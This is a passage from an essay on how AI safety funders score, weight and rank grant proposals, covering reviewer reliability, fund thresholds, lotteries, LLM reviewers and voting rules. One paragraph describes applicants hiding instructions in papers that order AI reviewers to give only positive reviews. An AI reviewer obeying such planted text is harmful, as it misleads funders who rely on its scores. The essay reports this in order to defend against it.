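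Open Philanthropy also objected in the essay to two habits that often come with formal scoring. The first was expecting staff to fully justify each grant in writing. Open Philanthropy feared that they would think ahead to the public explanation and avoid grants whose merits were real but hard to summarise, so it decided first, using internal notes, and had other staff write the public version afterwards. The second was having many people make the decision. Open Philanthropy argued that a compromise among evaluators with very different views might be reasonable but was unlikely to be extraordinarily good. It wanted the person who knew most about a field to make most of the choices in it.

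In the same essay, Open Philanthropy still names importance, neglectedness (how little attention others give a problem) and tractability as its key criteria, and recommends considering a grant's best and worst plausible outcomes. It also acknowledges a serious risk of bias, because staff were often friends with the people best placed to advise them or receive grants. The foundation accepted this because excluding friends would exclude some of its best sources of ideas, but it asked staff to disclose such connections to decision-makers and to look for opposing views.

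The two sides are closer than they sound, because the critic would let funders overrule a score and Open Philanthropy already expected its staff to explain a significant amount of their thinking to those who approved grants. They disagree about whether a bias towards grants that are easy to defend is worse than a bias towards grants that feel comfortable to the people making them. A private scoring sheet would reduce the second bias without doing much to increase the first, because nobody would have to defend the scores in public. But it would do nothing for applicants, who were half of the critic's concern.

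Evidence about results could help settle the matter. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed a study of those results and offered $1,500 for it. Counting successes would show whether hits-based giving produces hits, but not whether a rubric would have missed them. To find that out, a funder would have to score its proposals on a rubric, still fund some that ranked low, and wait to see how they turned out.

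### Showing applicants their scores

Another suggestion, which would take less work, is for funders to keep a simple chart for every application, recording why it did well or badly, and publish the overall figures. For example, applicants might learn that 20% of proposals would have been funded with a larger budget, or what share had a flawed theory of change. Funders could also automatically email each applicant some of their own scores. This could suit funders such as the Foresight Institute, which says it receives too many applications to give most people personal feedback.

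The team behind proposal C could learn a lot from even three scores. If the proposal scored high on importance and low on tractability, they would know that they should narrow the project and that they didn't need to explain further why alignment matters.

The usual worry is that applicants will game the criteria. One grantmaker said that advocacy groups scored on how many meetings they hold with Congress might schedule hundreds of pointless meetings with junior staff. The critic from 2025 answered that the funder could also score the quality of the meetings. He added that restaurants know in advance what food inspectors check, and that the easiest way for most of them to pass is to clean the kitchen. If the criteria are good measures of value, applicants who try to score well on them will produce better projects.

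Safety research has criteria of both kinds. A team can't easily invent a track record, but it can write a persuasive paragraph about its pathway to impact in an afternoon, and AI has made such paragraphs easier to write. *FundingClaw* (2026) presents a system of AI agents that writes whole grant proposals, and it gave human reviewers a rubric that guards against some obvious tricks. The rubric assigned a 1 for innovation to any proposal that relabelled standard practice as new, and it also reserved a 1 for plans with slogans and no technical specifics. Descriptions like these force applicants to supply details that an expert can check. A funder could also publish its criteria but not the weights, so that applicants know what to cover without knowing which strengths are most worth exaggerating.

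### Adding and multiplying

Suppose a panel scores the four invented proposals from 1 to 5 on importance, tractability and team. The funder can then combine the scores in several ways. The most common is a weighted sum:

weighted sum = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is a score on one criterion and each w is its weight. A funder can also multiply the scores:

product = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

| Proposal | Importance | Tractability | Team | Sum, equal weights | Sum, weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Importance × tractability |
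|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitoring agents | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4.0 | 16 |
| B: capability evaluations | 3 | 5 | 5 | **13** | 3.8 | 15 |
| C: alignment theory | 5 | 2 | 4 | 11 | **4.2** | 10 |
| D: protecting weights | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 3.4 | 12 |

Every column uses the same panel judgments, but each ranks a different proposal first. Equal weights put B first with 13 points. A funder that cares most about importance, with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, would rank C first with 4.2. Multiplying importance by tractability puts A first with 16 and C last with 10.

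A weighted sum assumes that strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another, and always at the same rate. With weights of 0.6 for importance and 0.2 for tractability, one extra point of importance makes up for losing three points of tractability. The score drops by the same amount whether tractability falls from 5 to 2 or from 4 to 1, although the second fall might leave a project with almost no chance of success. The assumption is reasonable when the criteria describe separate benefits. For example, a project might produce a useful tool and also train two new researchers, and the training would still be worth something if the tool failed.

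When a funder multiplies the scores, a low score on one criterion sharply reduces the total. Raising tractability from 1 to 2 doubles the total, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds only a quarter. This suits importance and tractability fairly well, because funding work on a vital problem does no good if the work makes no progress. But because a scale from 1 to 5 has no zero, a proposal with 5 for importance and 1 for tractability still gets 5 points, even if the panel meant that it had no chance of success.

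A wins in the last column because the funder both leaves out the team score and multiplies the other two. Multiplying all three scores gives B 75 and A 64. Adding importance and tractability gives each proposal 8, whereas multiplying them puts A ahead because its two scores are equal.

Funders can also combine the two approaches. The reviewers in *FundingClaw* gave an overall score that did not have to equal the average, and a critical weakness on any dimension was supposed to lower it. This leaves the reviewer to decide what counts as critical. A stricter funder could require at least a 3 on every criterion and then add up the scores of the proposals that pass. That minimum would remove C for its tractability and D for its team.

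Changing the weights can change which project ranks first without changing which projects get funded. A funder with $600,000 could go down each list in order, skipping any project it could no longer afford. It would fund B and C under either set of weights, even though B leads one list and C the other. If it ranked projects by importance times tractability instead, it would fund A and D.

### Reweighting the IAPS ranking

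O'Brien and colleagues multiplied importance by tractability because they thought an area had to do well on both to deserve priority. A funder who cared more about importance could instead double the importance score and add the tractability score. Based on the averages in their expert survey, the top six would then be as follows.

| New rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | 2 × importance + tractability | Original rank |
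|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 5.00 | 4.25 | 14.25 | 1 |
| 2 | Tests for deception, scheming, persuasion and situational awareness | 4.75 | 4.25 | 13.75 | 3 |
| 3 | CBRN evaluations | 4.67 | 4.33 | 13.67 | 2 |
| 4 | Monitoring and oversight of LLM agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 13.56 | 4 |
| 5 | Mechanistic understanding and limits of LLM reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 | 13.50 | 12 |
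| 6 | Cyber evaluations | 4.50 | 4.25 | 13.25 | 5 |

Mechanistic understanding, which studies how language models reason internally, rises from 12th to fifth. The new formula adds importance and tractability instead of multiplying them, and it gives importance more weight, which has the larger effect. Adding the two scores with equal weights would move the area only to a tie for ninth. Multiplying tractability by the square of importance, which also gives importance more weight, would put it fifth.

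Security research also gains under the new formula. Weight security, which covers proposal D, originally ranked 31st but now scores 12.25, level with control mechanisms for untrusted models, which originally ranked 15th. Confidential computing, which isolates a running model from the rest of a computer, scores 12.57 and would pass two of the original top 15. Respondents thought both areas were important but hard to advance with $10 million, so any formula that gives tractability less influence will favour them.

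The formula does produce these changes in rank, but they depend on few respondents. Only three rated the importance of mechanistic understanding, and all three gave it a 5. If one had given it a 4, its new score would have been 12.83 and it would have ranked 11th instead of fifth.

Multiplying scores can make the ranking depend on how the answers are numbered. If O'Brien and colleagues had numbered the answers from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5 before multiplying, mechanistic understanding would have dropped from 12th to 14th among the 15 areas. This renumbering wouldn't change a ranking based on weighted sums, because it subtracts the same amount from every total.

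### How weights and scales distort a ranking

A criterion has little effect on the ranking if all the proposals score nearly the same on it, whatever its weight. For example, a funder might give relevance a weight of 0.7 and team a weight of 0.3. If screening has already removed the irrelevant proposals, the rest might all get 4 for relevance, while their team scores run from 1 to 5. Relevance then adds 2.8 to every total, and the team score decides the order. This may be sensible if the proposals are equally relevant, but the funder would be wrong to tell applicants that 70% of the decision depended on relevance. If the scores are close only because reviewers are cautious, the funder can ask them to spread out their scores. *FundingClaw* did this by encouraging reviewers to use the full range and avoid clustering at 3.

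Overlapping criteria can count one quality twice. Suppose the funder adds "feasibility" to the three criteria for proposals A to D and weights all four equally, but reviewers take feasibility to mean the same thing as tractability. Tractability then has half the total weight, although the funder thought it had a quarter. The totals become 16 for A, 18 for B, 13 for C and 12 for D. B's lead over C grows from 2 points to 5, even though nobody has learned anything new about either project.

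Funders' criteria sometimes overlap. The AI Security Institute asks under feasibility whether a project can meet its goals within its budget, and under the team criterion whether the budget is reasonable. The Foresight Institute refers to short timelines under both impact and feasibility, so a slow project may lose points twice. A funder can merge such criteria or divide one weight between them. But correlated scores alone don't justify merging two criteria, because good teams may tend to choose tractable projects.

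Weights also mean little unless the scale is specified. If the funder marked importance out of 10 and the other two criteria out of 5, then added the marks, A, B and C would all have 16 points. The longer scale would have doubled the weight of importance without anyone deciding that it should. Expressing the weights as percentages doesn't solve this. A 60% weight for importance could be far too high if a 5 means averting a thousand deaths and a 1 means averting nine hundred, or far too low if a 5 means averting a million.

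A short time horizon penalises slow research. Proposal C got 2 for tractability, perhaps because the panel was thinking of what the team could do in two years. The panel might give C a 4 if it considered ten years instead. If the other scores stayed the same, C would then tie with B at 13 points under equal weights and come first on importance times tractability, with 20.

Several funders' rules set short time horizons. The Foresight Institute gives priority to projects with concrete results in one to three years, and Thinking Machines supports its grantees for up to six months. For the Alignment Project, the AI Security Institute recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly and six to 24 months for projects in general. The IAPS survey's two-year question also favours quick results. A funder that expects dangerous AI within three years may want to favour them. A funder unsure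 of the date could score each project over both periods, or set aside some money for slow work so that C doesn't compete with B on speed.

### Choosing and testing the weights

*Swing weighting* ties each weight to the range of scores it covers. The funder imagines a proposal with the worst score in the batch on every criterion, which for proposals A to D would be 3 for importance, 2 for tractability and 2 for team. The funder then decides which criterion would be most valuable to raise from worst to best, gives that swing 100 points, and rates the other swings relative to it.

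Suppose the funder gives 100 points to raising importance from 3 to 5, 80 to raising tractability from 2 to 5, and 20 to raising the team from 2 to 5. Dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The funder also converts each score to a position between worst and best:

position = (score − worst) ÷ (best − worst)

A's positions are 0.50, 0.67 and 0.67, so its total is 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.67 + 0.1 × 0.67 = 0.58. C gets 0.57, B gets 0.50 and D gets 0.38, so A now wins narrowly on a weighted sum. On the original scale, one point of importance still has a 0.6 share of the weight, as it did when C won. The result changed because the funder, when asked about specific improvements, gave less weight to the team and more to tractability.

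The results depend heavily on which proposals are in the batch. Suppose proposal E arrives with a 1 for importance and middling scores for everything else. It has no chance of winning, but the importance range now runs from 1 to 5. If the funder recalculates the positions and keeps the old weights, B moves from third place to first, scoring 0.75 to A's 0.71. The funder can avoid this by asking the swing question again, since a rise from 1 to 5 should be worth more than a rise from 3 to 5. It could also define fixed endpoints before any proposals arrive. Either way, the funder needs clear written descriptions of the scores, because nobody can judge what an improvement from 3 to 5 in importance is worth without knowing what a 3 and a 5 mean.

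*Sensitivity analysis* tests how far the weights can move before the result changes. Let w be the weight on importance, and split the rest equally between tractability and team. The totals are then:

- A = 4
- B = 5 − 2w
- C = 3 + 2w
- D = 2.5 + 1.5w

B comes first when w is below 0.5, and C comes first when it is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, A, B and C tie. The funder therefore only has to decide whether importance should count for more than the other two criteria together, not whether it deserves 60% or 70%.

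No choice of weights ranks D above A, because A scores at least as well on every criterion. Any argument for D over A has to rest on something outside the scores, such as D's price, which is half of A's.

Sensitivity analysis can't show which weights are right or which criteria the funder forgot. It can also miss a good option if the funder varies the weights in only one way. A wins outright with weights of 0.55 for importance, 0.40 for tractability and 0.05 for team, but it never did when the remainder was split equally. The scores need testing too, because B would have tied with A under equal weights if its team had received a 4 instead of a 5. A funder that tries many sets of weights after reading the proposals can usually find one that favours the project it already liked, so it should choose the weights and the range to test before it opens the applications.

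## How far reviewers' scores can be trusted

Changing the reviewers can change how the same proposals rank, just as changing the weights can. Two funders have described how they review proposals in enough detail to follow step by step. The Long-Term Future Fund relied mostly on one investigator for each application, while the Alignment Project put proposals through several stages with different people in charge.

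### One investigator and a threshold

At the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager, called the *principal investigator*, investigated each application and gave it the first score, from −5 to +5. Scores from other managers were optional.

The average score an application needed for funding from the Long-Term Future Fund depended on how much money the fund had. According to the fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, the threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 until July 2023, and 2.9 in August 2023, when good applications were plentiful and donations were scarce. One manager described a common kind of applicant as a recent graduate of a leading university who wanted to do independent research and showed some promise but nothing exceptional. The median application of this kind would have scored a little over 2.0, so the fund would have accepted it in October 2022 but rejected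 it in December.

Fund managers scored carefully only near the funding threshold, because they were mainly estimating whether an application would reach it. They spent little time deciding whether an obvious success deserved a 4 or a 4.5. This saves time if the fund only needs a yes or no, but makes the scores less useful as a ranking. The Long-Term Future Fund once ranked six months of applications by mean score to show donors what extra money would buy, and warned that the order probably didn't match any manager's own views very well.

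The later scores probably also depended on the first one. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), which shares people with the Long-Term Future Fund, uses almost the same procedure, and its *Our grantmaking process* adds that the other managers read the investigator's written assessment before they score. People tend to give a number close to one they have just seen, which psychologists call *anchoring*. An assessment that argues for a grant could have the same effect even without a number.

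Suppose three managers score proposal D, on protecting model weights, and the threshold is 2.9. The second and third managers each choose a score halfway between their own opinion and the investigator's.

| Manager | Independent score | Score after reading the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Second manager | 2.00 | 2.75 |
| Third manager | 2.40 | 2.95 |
| Mean | 2.63 (reject) | 3.07 (fund) |

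The investigator's opinion was supposed to carry a third of the weight but now carries two-thirds. The gap between the highest and lowest scores has also halved, so anyone looking for disagreements to discuss is less likely to notice this one.

Managers can be right to move towards the investigator's view, because the investigator has usually spent the most time on the application. For example, a manager who learns from the assessment that D's team has already built a working prototype should raise their score. The fund could ask managers for a quick score before they read the assessment and another afterwards. The difference would show how much the assessment changed their scores, but not whether the change was justified.

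Optional scoring also makes the mean depend on which managers choose to score an application. Suppose the investigator gives proposal C, on alignment theory, a 2.5. Of the five other managers, one works on theory and would give it 4.5, and the other four would give it 1.5. If only the theorist adds a score, the mean is 3.5 and C is funded, but if all five do, the mean is 2.17 and C is rejected. The theorist may be the best judge of C, so the first result isn't necessarily worse. But a manager might also score an application because they like the applicant, and nobody could tell from the mean which reason applied.

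In practice, many applications had only one thorough reader. The fund's chair, who stepped down in 2023, wrote that by default one manager looked at most applications and the chair then gave them a second look. Managers generally worked three to ten hours a week for the fund. The fund received 878 applications in the year to March 2023, about 17 a week, and funded 263.

The Long-Term Future Fund was still comparing applications with a threshold in late 2024, when its *The Grant Decision Boundary* described fictionalised versions of grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected. In July 2025 its parent organisation merged with the Centre for Effective Altruism, which would also review the managers' recommendations, according to *EA Funds and CEA are merging*. The fund is now closing, and its managers are using their normal process for existing applicants and sending much of the remaining money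 through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that uses the Survival and Flourishing Fund's algorithm. The ARM Fund says its own threshold is probably between 2.5 and 3. The Transformative AI Fund has promised quarterly reports on what it funds and why, but its launch announcement didn't include a scoring rule.

Small funds also struggle to find reviewers who don't know the applicants. One former manager of the Long-Term Future Fund became sceptical of a system that moved money mostly within existing social circles and with little supervision. The arrangements for closing the fund raise a similar problem. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, started Lightcone Commons and will help evaluate projects in its first round. Lightcone waived its 3% platform fee and 2% evaluator fee on the fund's money to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A reader of *Closing the LTFF, Spending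 Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* replied that the more important conflict is in who receives the grants, because many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the evaluators.

Waiving fees doesn't stop fund managers from scoring their friends' applications. A fund could forbid this, but if it usually gets only one or two scores for each application, the rule might leave nobody qualified to judge.

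### The Alignment Project's stages

The AI Security Institute received applications for the Alignment Project from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Its published procedure had five steps:

1. Staff checked whether applicants were eligible and carried out initial due diligence.
2. *Research Sponsors*, experts whom the institute assigns to projects, judged short expressions of interest against the five criteria.
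3. Shortlisted applicants worked with a sponsor for three or four weeks to improve their proposals.
4. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the full applications and made recommendations.
5. A Selection Board made the funding decisions.

Most applications were rejected at the second step, before the most thorough reviewing began. Only about one in eight applications reached the shortlist, but about three in five shortlisted projects then received money. At the second step, sponsors had to judge each project from up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and 200 on the budget. The AI Security Institute's guidance allowed one week between the application deadline and the first results.

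The institute kept sponsors off the final panel "to avoid advocacy bias". This is sensible, since someone who has spent a month improving a proposal will probably want it to win. But the sponsors still had considerable influence, because they did the first screening and then helped write what the panel read. A panel can't easily tell whether a proposal looks good because the project is strong or because a sponsor helped write it.

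The institute also assembled an advisory board of well-known researchers. The UK government said at the project's launch that the board guided it, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology later said the board led it. The UK AI Security Institute says more specifically that the advisers guide the project's direction and research focus. Under the published procedure, they have no part in scoring proposals or choosing the 60 winners, so their main influence was probably on which topics the project invited.

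Two of the advisers have ties to organisations involved in the project. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that is one of the 60 grantees. Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, and OpenAI later became one of the project's funders. Neither tie is evidence of favouritism. The AI Security Institute said it would consider conflicts of interest from the second step onwards. It could reassure outsiders by publishing who withdrew from which decisions.

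The coalition includes other companies with an interest in the results. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services joined at the start, and Microsoft joined with OpenAI in February 2026. The coalition also includes government bodies from Canada and Australia and several philanthropic funders. The dates support OpenAI's statement that its gift did not influence the selection process, since the institute had planned to notify winners in November 2025, before OpenAI joined. However, that statement covers only OpenAI's gift. The institute also let funders score applications by their own criteria, and it did not name the funders that might do so.

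A company could also affect the choice of projects without influencing reviewers' scores. For example, researchers who hope to get money from OpenAI in a later round might avoid proposing a study that could embarrass the company. Excluding donors from the review process wouldn't prevent this.

### Whether reviewers agree

Neither funder has a published test of whether a second set of reviewers would have chosen the same projects. There is better evidence from medical research, where Pier and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They gave 25 real applications for cancer research to 43 reviewers, who scored them from 1 (best) to 9 and listed strengths and weaknesses. On average, two reviewers of the same application agreed no more closely than two reviewers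 of different applications.

Reviewers also disagreed about how to turn criticisms into numbers. Those who listed more weaknesses in an application tended to give it a worse score, but one reviewer might give a 2 and another a 4 after listing similar weaknesses. Written descriptions of each score could reduce this disagreement, but they would help less when reviewers notice different weaknesses.

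Researchers often measure agreement between reviewers as *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals. A reliability of 1 means that every reviewer gives a proposal the same score, and 0 means that one reviewer's score doesn't help predict another's. Pier and colleagues found a reliability of roughly zero, which sounds as if NIH might as well choose proposals at random.

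That would be the wrong conclusion, because all 25 applications had eventually won funding, some after revision. If every proposal is good, reviewers have few real differences to detect. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) examined the full range of applications to NIH and to another American reviewing body, and found reliabilities above 0.6. Among only the best applications, estimated reliability often fell to zero. Reviewers could tell weak proposals from strong ones but had much more trouble ranking the strong ones.

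A funder can improve reliability by averaging more scores. If r is the reliability of one reviewer and k is the number of reviewers, then:

reliability of the mean = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the correlation between two reviewers' scores is 0.3, a single reviewer's score has a reliability of 0.30, the average of three reviewers' scores has 0.56, and the average of ten has 0.81. Going from one reviewer to three therefore improves reliability about as much as going from three to ten. At the Long-Term Future Fund, where one manager read most applications, a second independent reader would probably have helped more than extra hours from the first.

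The formula assumes that reviewers' errors are independent, but discussion can break that assumption. In an earlier paper on the same experiment, *Your comments are meaner than your score* (2017), Pier and colleagues compared scores before and after panels met. Members of a panel agreed more after talking, but different panels agreed less with each other. A funder who watched only one panel might have mistaken its growing agreement for accuracy.

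NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, ran a similar test in 2021 by sending 882 submissions to two separate committees. Beygelzimer and colleagues (2021) report in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* that the committees reached different decisions on 23% of them. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced disagreement on about 35%. Each committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. These reviewers are much more like the people who judge safety proposals, and they were reviewing finished papers, which should be easier to judge than plans.

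### Whether high scores lead to better results

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, so a funder also needs to know whether projects with better scores achieve more. In *Big names or big ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) studied more than 130,000 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. After they accounted for differences such as the applicant's publication record and institution, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer follow-on patents. Reviewers apparently had useful information beyond what was in an applicant's CV.

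In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the data. They kept only the 102,740 grants that had scored in the best 20%, because NIH had become much more selective and now rarely funded those with worse scores. Within that group, the scores were poor at separating more productive grants from less productive ones.

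Both results can be true. Li and Agha included years when NIH funded much weaker applications, so their scores covered a wider range of quality. Fang and colleagues asked whether a funder today can trust the difference between a very good score and an excellent one, and found that it mostly can't. A safety funder that accepts 7% of applications, as the Alignment Project did, faces the same question when it makes its final choices.

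Neither study can show how well NIH distinguished projects that would succeed from those that would fail, because neither followed the rejected projects. Those projects might have failed, in which case rejecting them was the reviewers' most valuable work, and neither study measured it. Rejected proposals are hard to follow because many are never carried out and others change beyond recognition after finding money elsewhere.

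In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence looked up what became of the submissions from a NeurIPS experiment they had run in 2014. Among accepted papers, review scores had no correlation with citations seven years later. Among rejected papers, many of which had appeared elsewhere, those with better scores tended to be cited more. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying the best ones.

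There is less evidence for AI safety grants. Sempere (2021), in *2018–2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked back at 23 of the fund's early grants. Of the 17 he could judge, six had done better than expected, five about as well as expected, three less well than hoped, and three had not succeeded. He found very little information about the other six.

This is a respectable result for risky grants to individuals, but it rests on one person's judgment and measures success against expectations, which may have been low. It also doesn't test the scoring, because it doesn't compare grants that managers rated highly with grants that barely passed. According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, EA Funds has agreed to an outside evaluation of the Transformative AI Fund, with a set of evaluations planned for early 2027. By then the fund will have made some grants,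 but few will have had time to succeed or fail.

Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund that scored between 2.0 and 2.5 got money before November 2022 and usually didn't afterwards, because the fund's threshold changed. An evaluator could learn more at little expense by finding out what both groups of applicants went on to do. The comparison wouldn't be perfect, because managers scored with the threshold at the time in mind, so a 2.3 may have meant something different after the change. It would still be one of the few studies of rejected safety projects.

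The medical finding about close calls probably applies to AI safety too, since it also appears in machine learning and doesn't depend on anything specific to medicine. Agreement may be even lower among safety reviewers, because they dispute the problem as well as the solutions. Cancer researchers who disagree about a proposal still agree that cancer is bad and roughly how many people it kills. The ARM Fund, by contrast, says its grantmakers hold a broad range of views on the specific dangers of AI and when they might arise.

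The evidence on results applies less well to AI safety. Citations are a poor measure of how much harm a project prevents, particularly for proposal D, whose team might protect a model without publishing anything. Safety reviewers also often judge small grant applications from people they know, which gives them more information and more bias than an NIH panel has.

### Drawing lots near the threshold

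If reviewers can't reliably rank the proposals near the threshold, a funder can use a *partial lottery*, in which reviewers reject the weak proposals, fund any that are clearly outstanding, and choose at random among the rest.

Many funding decisions can depend on which panel members' scores happen to count. In *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011) repeatedly resampled panel members' scores for 2,705 Australian health research proposals. About 9% of the proposals were funded every time, 61% were never funded, and the other 29% were funded in some resamples but not others.

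Suppose a safety funder has $600,000 and its reviewers are confident only about proposal B, on capability evaluations. Funding B uses $300,000, which leaves too little for A, which costs $400,000. If the reviewers see no clear difference between C and D, the funder can choose between them by a lottery with even odds. This does little harm if C and D really are about equally good, and it spares the reviewers a long argument they probably couldn't settle on the merits. It also prevents reviewers from favoring a friend in a close case.

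The Health Research Council of New Zealand uses a simple lottery for its Explorer Grants, which fund unusual and potentially transformative ideas. A panel checks that each proposal is viable and fits the scheme, and those that pass enter the draw. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu et al., 2020) surveyed 325 applicants and received 126 replies. Of those who replied, 63% found a lottery acceptable for Explorer Grants, but only 40% supported one for other kinds of grant. Previous winners were more favourable. Most respondents said the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent on their application, so it mainly saved reviewers' time.

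The Swiss National Science Foundation chooses more carefully which proposals enter its lottery. Heyard and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*. A statistical model estimates each proposal's rank, with a range of uncertainty, and adjusts for some reviewers being stricter than others. A proposal enters the lottery if its range crosses the funding line. The size of the lottery therefore depends on how much reviewers disagree.

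The British Academy has used partial randomisation for its small research grants since 2022 and has reported more applicants and award holders from under-represented groups. Publicity about the change could explain some of the increase. It is still unclear whether lotteries fund better research, because the published results mostly concern fairness, workload and applicants' opinions.

A major advantage of a lottery is that it lets a funder measure what its money achieved. Only chance separates winners from losers among the proposals in the draw, so the funder can follow both groups and compare their results. A safety funder would need to run many draws before it learned much, because a rare great success could easily be in either group.

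Lotteries suit some safety proposals badly. Reviewers need a way to exclude potentially harmful projects before the draw, since a middling average score could otherwise be enough to enter them. An average can also hide strong disagreement. If one expert gives proposal C a 5 and another gives it a 0, the proposal may land in the same group as one that everyone found mediocre. As with the divided ratings in the IAPS survey, the funder should hear both experts' reasons before it holds the draw.

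### Language models as reviewers

Funders have also begun to test whether language models can help review proposals. Stanford Impact Labs, which funds research on social problems, receives more than 70 letters of interest a year. Generalist reviewers score them on a shared rubric and shortlist about 15, which subject experts then examine. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a system of AI agents built to help with the shortlisting.

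The agents first wrote a literature review and several analyses of each proposal. Another agent then compared proposals two at a time and decided which was stronger, in more than a thousand matches. The system turned the results into a ranking with *Elo ratings*, which chess players use. The expected score of proposal X against proposal Y is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Y's rating − X's rating) ÷ 400))

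After each match, a proposal's rating changes by a fixed number times the difference between its actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and its expected score. A proposal therefore gains more by beating a strong rival than a weak one. If the fixed number is 32, beating an equal opponent adds 16 points, while beating one rated 200 points higher adds about 24.

The AI system ranked the whole pool in two days for about $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual process. In a test on more than 200 past applications, it matched the generalist reviewers at identifying the proposals the organisation eventually funded.

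This comparison measures agreement with past decisions, and nobody knows whether those decisions were right. The comparison may understate the AI system's ability, because a proposal that the generalists overlooked could not win. If the system picked a good proposal that they had missed, the test would count that choice as an error. But a system that searches the literature might find news of past awards, which would make its predictions look better than they were. The organisation's account doesn't mention a safeguard against this.

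A thousand matches also provide less evidence than they seem to. With 70 proposals, each would play about 29 matches, which should remove most of the random variation in the agent's verdicts but not any preference it has in every match. If the model underrates mathematical work, proposal C will lose 29 times for the same reason. Stanford Impact Labs found that AI shortlisting might affect some fields or methods more than others, but said it couldn't yet tell whether this reflected bias or better judgment.

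The organisation handled anchoring well in its live test. Staff ran the normal review first and did not show decision-makers the AI reports until they were about to settle the final shortlist. The reports contained points that human reviewers had missed, and they influenced decisions about marginal proposals. They also helped staff find suitable experts for the next stage, which carries little risk because staff can easily ignore a poor suggestion.

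Other funders have used AI more narrowly. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés et al., 2024) describes a pilot at the "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain. Models trained on past applications flagged proposals that seemed unlikely to succeed, and human experts checked the flagged ones before the foundation rejected any. This check protects good proposals that are flagged by mistake, provided the experts don't simply trust the flag. The Research on Research Institute has published a handbook for funders on responsible uses of AI, *Funding by Algorithm* (2025).

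Language models have some biases that human panels don't. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng and colleagues (2023) asked models to compare two answers, then swapped their order. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time. Current models are far more capable, but a funder comparing proposals in pairs should still judge every pair in both orders. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models also favor text they wrote themselves. If this also holds for proposals, an applicant could gain an advantage by writing with the model the funder uses to review.

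Applicants can also try to manipulate an AI reviewer directly. In 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden instructions to AI reviewers, such as an order to give only positive reviews. Some were in white text or tiny type that a person would not notice. A funder can remove hidden text fairly easily, but it's much harder to stop an applicant from scoring 50 drafts with a model at home and submitting the one that scores highest.

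*Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* suggests a useful way to test an LLM reviewer. A funder can damage a proposal in a known way and see whether the model lowers its score. For instance, it could cut proposal A's budget below what the work would cost, or remove the only security specialist from D's team. The funder can then find out which flaws the model misses before any real applicant depends on its scores, and can run the same test on its human reviewers.

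## How the voting rule changes which projects win

Two reasonable rules for combining the same reviewers' scores can produce different winners. Suppose five reviewers score the four invented proposals on the −5 to +5 scale that the Long-Term Future Fund used, where a negative score means the project would do harm.

| Reviewer | A: monitoring agents | B: capability evaluations | C: alignment theory | D: protecting weights |
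|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| **Mean** | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| **Median** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Highest score** | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

A funder that averages the scores and sets its threshold at 2.5 would fund A and B. If it used the *median*, the middle of the five scores when sorted, only A would pass. If it ranked proposals by their highest score, C would come first and A last, even though every reviewer thought A was good.

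*Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) tested how stable such rules are on real reviews. The researchers used 119 proposals for telescope time, each with six to eight scores, and randomly split each proposal's scores into two halves. They ranked all the proposals once from each half, then counted the pairs of proposals that the two rankings put in opposite orders, with a tie counting as half. The rankings disagreed on about 36% of pairs when they used means, 37% with medians, 41% with highest scores and 44% with lowest scores. Two random rankings would disagree on 50%.

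The mean was the most stable rule, though only slightly more stable than the median. A stable rule can still be inaccurate, because both halves of a panel will reproduce any bias that all the reviewers share.

### Points for rank

Some organisations ask reviewers to rank proposals instead of scoring them. Reviewers for the ALMA radio telescope, for example, each rank ten proposals. One way to combine rankings is the *Borda count*. A proposal gets one point for every proposal that a reviewer ranks below it, and the funder adds up its points from all the reviewers.

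| Reviewer | Order, best first | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, B, A, D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | C, B, A, D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
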